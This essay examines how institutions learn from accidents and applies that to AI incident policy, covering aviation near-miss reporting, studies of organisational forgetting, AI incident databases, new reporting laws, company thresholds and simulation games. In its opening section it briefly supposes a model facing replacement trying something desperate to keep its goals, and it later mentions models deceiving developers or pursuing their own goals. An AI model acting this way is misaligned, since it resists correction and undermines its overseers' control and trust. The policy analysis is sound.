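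Early arguments about AI catastrophe, associated especially with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggested there would be little warning. They held that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so every precaution had to be taken before then. Some people in AI safety now expect more warning. Because companies replace their models often, a model might expect to lose its current goals and try something desperate before it is strong enough to succeed. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its abilities and fail in public.

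Some people want to have policies ready for when an incident makes them politically possible. Their best argument is that governments seldom act on abstract risks, and that politicians who act after a disaster tend to use whatever someone has already written. The thalidomide disaster revived Senator Kefauver's failing drug bill, but the resulting law only partly addressed what had gone wrong, and an AI bill written before an incident could have the same problem. People who have waited years for an opening may also be tempted to exaggerate an ambiguous incident. They could guard against this by publishing beforehand which events they would and would not consider serious.

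Others expect the public to misread the incident, either as a minor bug or, as in Elmore's story of the intensive-care deaths, as an ordinary equipment failure. Even an unmistakable disaster can push people in the wrong direction, as when many Americans turned against vaccines after Covid-19. The first unmistakable AI disaster could also be irreversible. People who hold this view want to persuade the public now, because people recognise a danger more easily if they already understand it. That is a good reason to start early, but timing still matters, because more people will listen to the same argument in the week after an incident. Many also find it callous to hope for a disaster, but it is possible to prepare for one without hoping for it.

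A third group thinks argument and attention can be enough. Politicians can wait for the first oil spill because it is unlikely to kill any of them, but an AI catastrophe might kill everyone. Once politicians understand this, they should treat AI as seriously as a possible war. This group cites nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. The example only partly supports them. In 1939 physicists did persuade the American government that an atomic bomb might be possible, but it eventually responded by building one, so convincing a government that a technology is powerful may make it want the technology more. Serious proposals for international control came in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms.

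People who think the risk of catastrophe is tiny worry instead that one frightening incident will delay technology that saves lives. Deaths caused by self-driving cars already get far more attention than those caused by human drivers, which are much more common.

All of these people could agree on a more modest use for accidents and near misses, which is to give engineers real failures to study in detail, as they do in aviation.

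### Reporting and investigation in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential reporting system to close this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine them or suspend their licence. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

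Because people read near misses so differently, it helps if specialists compare many of them. Chance also matters less in larger counts. A count of n independent events typically varies by about the square root of n, so a year with one accident could easily have had none or two, while a count of 400 near misses would vary by only about 20, or 5%. But reporting is voluntary, so a rise from 400 to 500 might mean only that more pilots had heard of the reporting scheme.

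The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can demand evidence and publish its findings, but it can't write rules or punish anyone, and lawyers can't use its official conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages. These limits make it easier for companies to cooperate.

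American airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s. Confidential reports and independent investigations probably helped, but so did better engines, flight simulators and automatic collision warnings. The effect of the reports is hard to isolate because no one can observe how accident rates would have changed without them.

Collecting reports of near misses also achieves little if nobody has to act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around that airport 15,214 times in just over three years, including 85 times when they came extremely close. The FAA had this information but had not moved the helicopter route.

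AI has no investigator with comparable powers. OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the July break-in, but it chose them itself. A public investigator could demand a company's logs even if the company did not want an investigation. Confidentiality would be harder to arrange than in aviation because few companies build the most capable models, so insiders could often guess the source of an anonymous report. Companies also guard their training methods, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help the next attacker.

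### How organisations learn and forget

Aviation's methods assume that organisations can learn from failure. *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) tested this on rocket launches, where failures are common and hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study analysed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After one year, they kept an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes.

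If knowledge fades at a constant rate, an organisation would lose half of what it learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what it learned from a success in about eight months. After a long run of successes, it would therefore have forgotten most of what it learned from its old failures and kept little from its recent flights.

Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned little from near misses. When the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam in 2002, NASA barely investigated. After foam destroyed Columbia the next year, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. Desai advises managers to study small failures and near misses without waiting for a large failure (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

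The advice is sensible, but the percentages may reflect a flaw in the statistical method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticises the common practice of predicting each outcome from an organisation's running totals of successes and failures. Suppose a company's launches fail purely at random. If we group them by the number of earlier failures, each completed group is a string of successes ending in one failure, because that failure moves the next launch into a new group. Within each group, the failure therefore always comes when the running total of successes is highest. As a result, successes appear to make failure more likely and past failures appear to make it less likely, even though the company has learned nothing.

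The critics confirmed this by simulating 1,000 outcomes with a 1% failure rate and no learning. The usual method still showed strong learning from failure. They then used a different method on real liver transplants, checking whether a death changed the results of the surgeon's or hospital's next few operations, and found little evidence of learning. In some versions of the analysis, one failure predicted another. They did not reanalyse the rocket data, and extra controls can reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai may therefore still be right, but the 89% figure is too uncertain for a company to plan its safety training around.

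*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) proposes that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and neglecting it. After a serious error, they make safety the priority and put less effort into efficiency and innovation. As the memory of the error fades, they return to those other goals and neglect safety, which leads to the next error. The paper develops this idea from the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tests it on drug companies.

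Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes* describes a study of 146 companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards, those companies did more drug testing and applied for fewer patents, but the change faded. The researchers mention staff turnover, new leaders, reorganisations and long quiet periods as reasons companies forget.

A company in such a cycle could be too cautious just after an error and complacent several years later, while its caution looks about right on average. Years without serious errors are at least weak evidence of safety, and the company may have fixed the fault, so Polidoro goes too far in arguing that such a period never justifies paying less attention to safety.

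The obvious remedy is to give safety work its own budget and staff, so that it doesn't compete with new products every quarter. Neither the rocket study nor the drug study tested this. Research on forgetting is also at an early stage, and Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, is still trying to encourage other researchers to study it.

### What AI incident databases can count

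An organisation can forget its own failures, but a public database keeps them available to everyone. It also lets researchers study types of incident instead of reacting to the most famous one. The databases are much less useful for measuring whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things:

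reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

If use doubles and the share of harms reported rises by half, the count triples although AI is no more dangerous per use.

It is also unclear how many harms one entry represents. Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests, and three were broad reports, including one about a statement by OpenAI on its users. The estimated number of harms behind the entries rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000, presumably almost entirely because of the broad reports.

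Mandatory reports are better than news coverage for measuring how often incidents happen. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and the distance their cars drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws on the news. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years, reported after an average delay of 170 days, and had none for more than half of the months.

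Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical corrections alone cannot recover the true risk from such data. They suggest that expert panels use the data to judge which phase a type of harm has reached, such as rare, rapidly expanding or under control, much as health officials did during the pandemic. Policymakers could then act before good data are available, but the experts' own experiences would influence their judgement.

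Careless use of the databases can also cause unnecessary alarm. The AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a newspaper headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Companies rarely contribute to the public record of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. In half the cases, the company never listed that type of risk, before or after the incident. Only 1% of incidents led a company to rewrite its description of the risk.

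Companies may still have learned something, because they write these filings for investors and may have changed their products without mentioning it. Disclosure can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But they also cite research on cybersecurity, where official guidance led companies to list the risk even when they had little exposure to it, and the warnings became less informative.

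#### The new reporting duties

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The American deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
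| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and some users | Usually 15 days | Planned for August 2026, but the EU moved to delay the rules on these systems to December 2027 or later |

These reporting duties should reduce the dependence on journalists, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the duties are narrow. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of companies and very serious events, and neither requires the companies to tell the public. European companies report to different authorities depending on the system, and nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

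Near misses mostly fall outside these laws. In California, for instance, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. A law that covers mainly disasters will leave regulators with only a few dramatic cases to learn from, the problem that aviation's confidential reports were meant to solve.

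### Thresholds set in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what it will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. The decision then depends less on the mood after an incident, and the company can act before anything has gone wrong. A general promise to act on strong evidence is weaker, because people can still argue later about whether the evidence is strong enough. Dario Amodei's statement that much more significant action may eventually be necessary if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger has this weakness.

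Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told them that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on a doubling observed in its current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

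As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic's research is heading. The announcement is a good example of learning from a trend without waiting for an accident. Companies can face legal liability for misleading investors, which makes a statement in a share offering more credible than one in a blog post. But the company was judging itself, and its expectations are harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

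Measurement had been a problem for months. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case explaining how the company had reduced the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all its later, clearly stronger models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. When a measurement becomes too uncertain to trust, it is sensible to take the precaution anyway if the burden is small, and a report is much less of a burden than a pause.

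Anthropic gave up the expensive precaution later that month. Its previous policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain level unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no point in acting alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments.

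The executive's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company may just let a less careful one take the lead. But competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge, and a threshold that a company removes once it becomes burdensome offers little protection against complacency. The pledge would be more credible if an outside body had to approve any weakening of the policy, or if changes applied only to models whose training had not yet begun.

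### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Thresholds mainly protect against doing too little, while expiry dates and scheduled reviews protect against keeping a rule after the danger that led to it has passed. A rule with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again when people are calmer.

Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress used the opportunity to end the practice, but only because Edward Snowden had by then revealed it.

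A useful rule with an expiry date can also lapse because attention has moved elsewhere. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it after ten years, while researchers were still disputing whether it had saved lives. An AI safety law with a five-year limit could lapse in the same way if those years passed without a serious incident, and the companies it restrained would have five years to prepare a campaign against its renewal.

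For rules against rare disasters, a scheduled review is therefore safer than automatic expiry. The fees that American drug companies pay for faster drug reviews are close to a compromise between the two. The fees lapse every five years unless Congress renews them, but the requirement to prove that drugs are safe and effective stays in force. Congress can therefore revisit the speed of approval regularly without reopening the whole law.

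Rules can also be reviewed too often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. AI was changing quickly, so some revisions may have been improvements, but staff and outsiders can hardly test how well a rule works if it changes every month. Reviewing AI rules every year or two, and sooner only after an event specified in advance, would leave time to collect evidence and make it harder to rewrite the rules in a panic.

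### Games and talks as substitutes for experience

None of these remedies gives people the feeling of having lived through a failure, which may change behaviour in ways that facts don't. A simulation might provide some of that feeling without the harm, as the simulated market crash seemed to do in the experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have decided, and may keep its choices secret. A facilitator then announces what happens. Races between the teams often ended in military action by the losing side. Players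 who ran companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but neglect it in their own plans.

These results come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Because they decided the consequences of players' actions, the outcomes partly reflect what they already believed. They did not measure players' attitudes before and after the game, so the study can't show whether playing changed anyone's willingness to take risks.

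The study contains hints about the facilitators themselves, who became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, although every war they had seen was fictional. A policymaker who plays one vivid game could similarly overreact by treating the designer's assumptions as experience. The facilitators also admit that, despite years of simulating rapid AI progress, they were emotionally unprepared when it suddenly appeared in a real product.

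The players were an unusual group too. At least 39 sessions included people working or training to work in AI development or governance, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. These people have the most use for the practice, but the game may add little to what they already believe. A sceptical minister might react differently or refuse to play.

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 did include a survey of people's views beforehand. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people,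 out of about 180 present, whose responses could be matched across identical surveys at the start and end.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Mean confidence in their estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one range. Most participants, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

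Under Bayes' rule, newcomers would also change their views the most, but they may simply be the easiest to persuade, and they had just spent an hour with a speaker who argued for one answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, even though the survey was anonymous.

Self-selection can't explain why the same people changed their answers during the evening, but it limits what we can infer from their answers about anyone else. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their initial median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who think the idea is absurd probably didn't attend, and the same talk might have changed their views less or even made them more dismissive.

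The Harvard survey also ended with the event, so nobody knows whether the higher estimates lasted. It tested the effect of an argument rather than an experience. To find out whether simulated experience adds anything, researchers could recruit officials with no particular interest in AI risk and randomly assign half of them to play through an incident while the others read a report containing the same facts. They could then compare both groups' beliefs and risk preferences before the exercise and a year later to see whether playing had a lasting effect.
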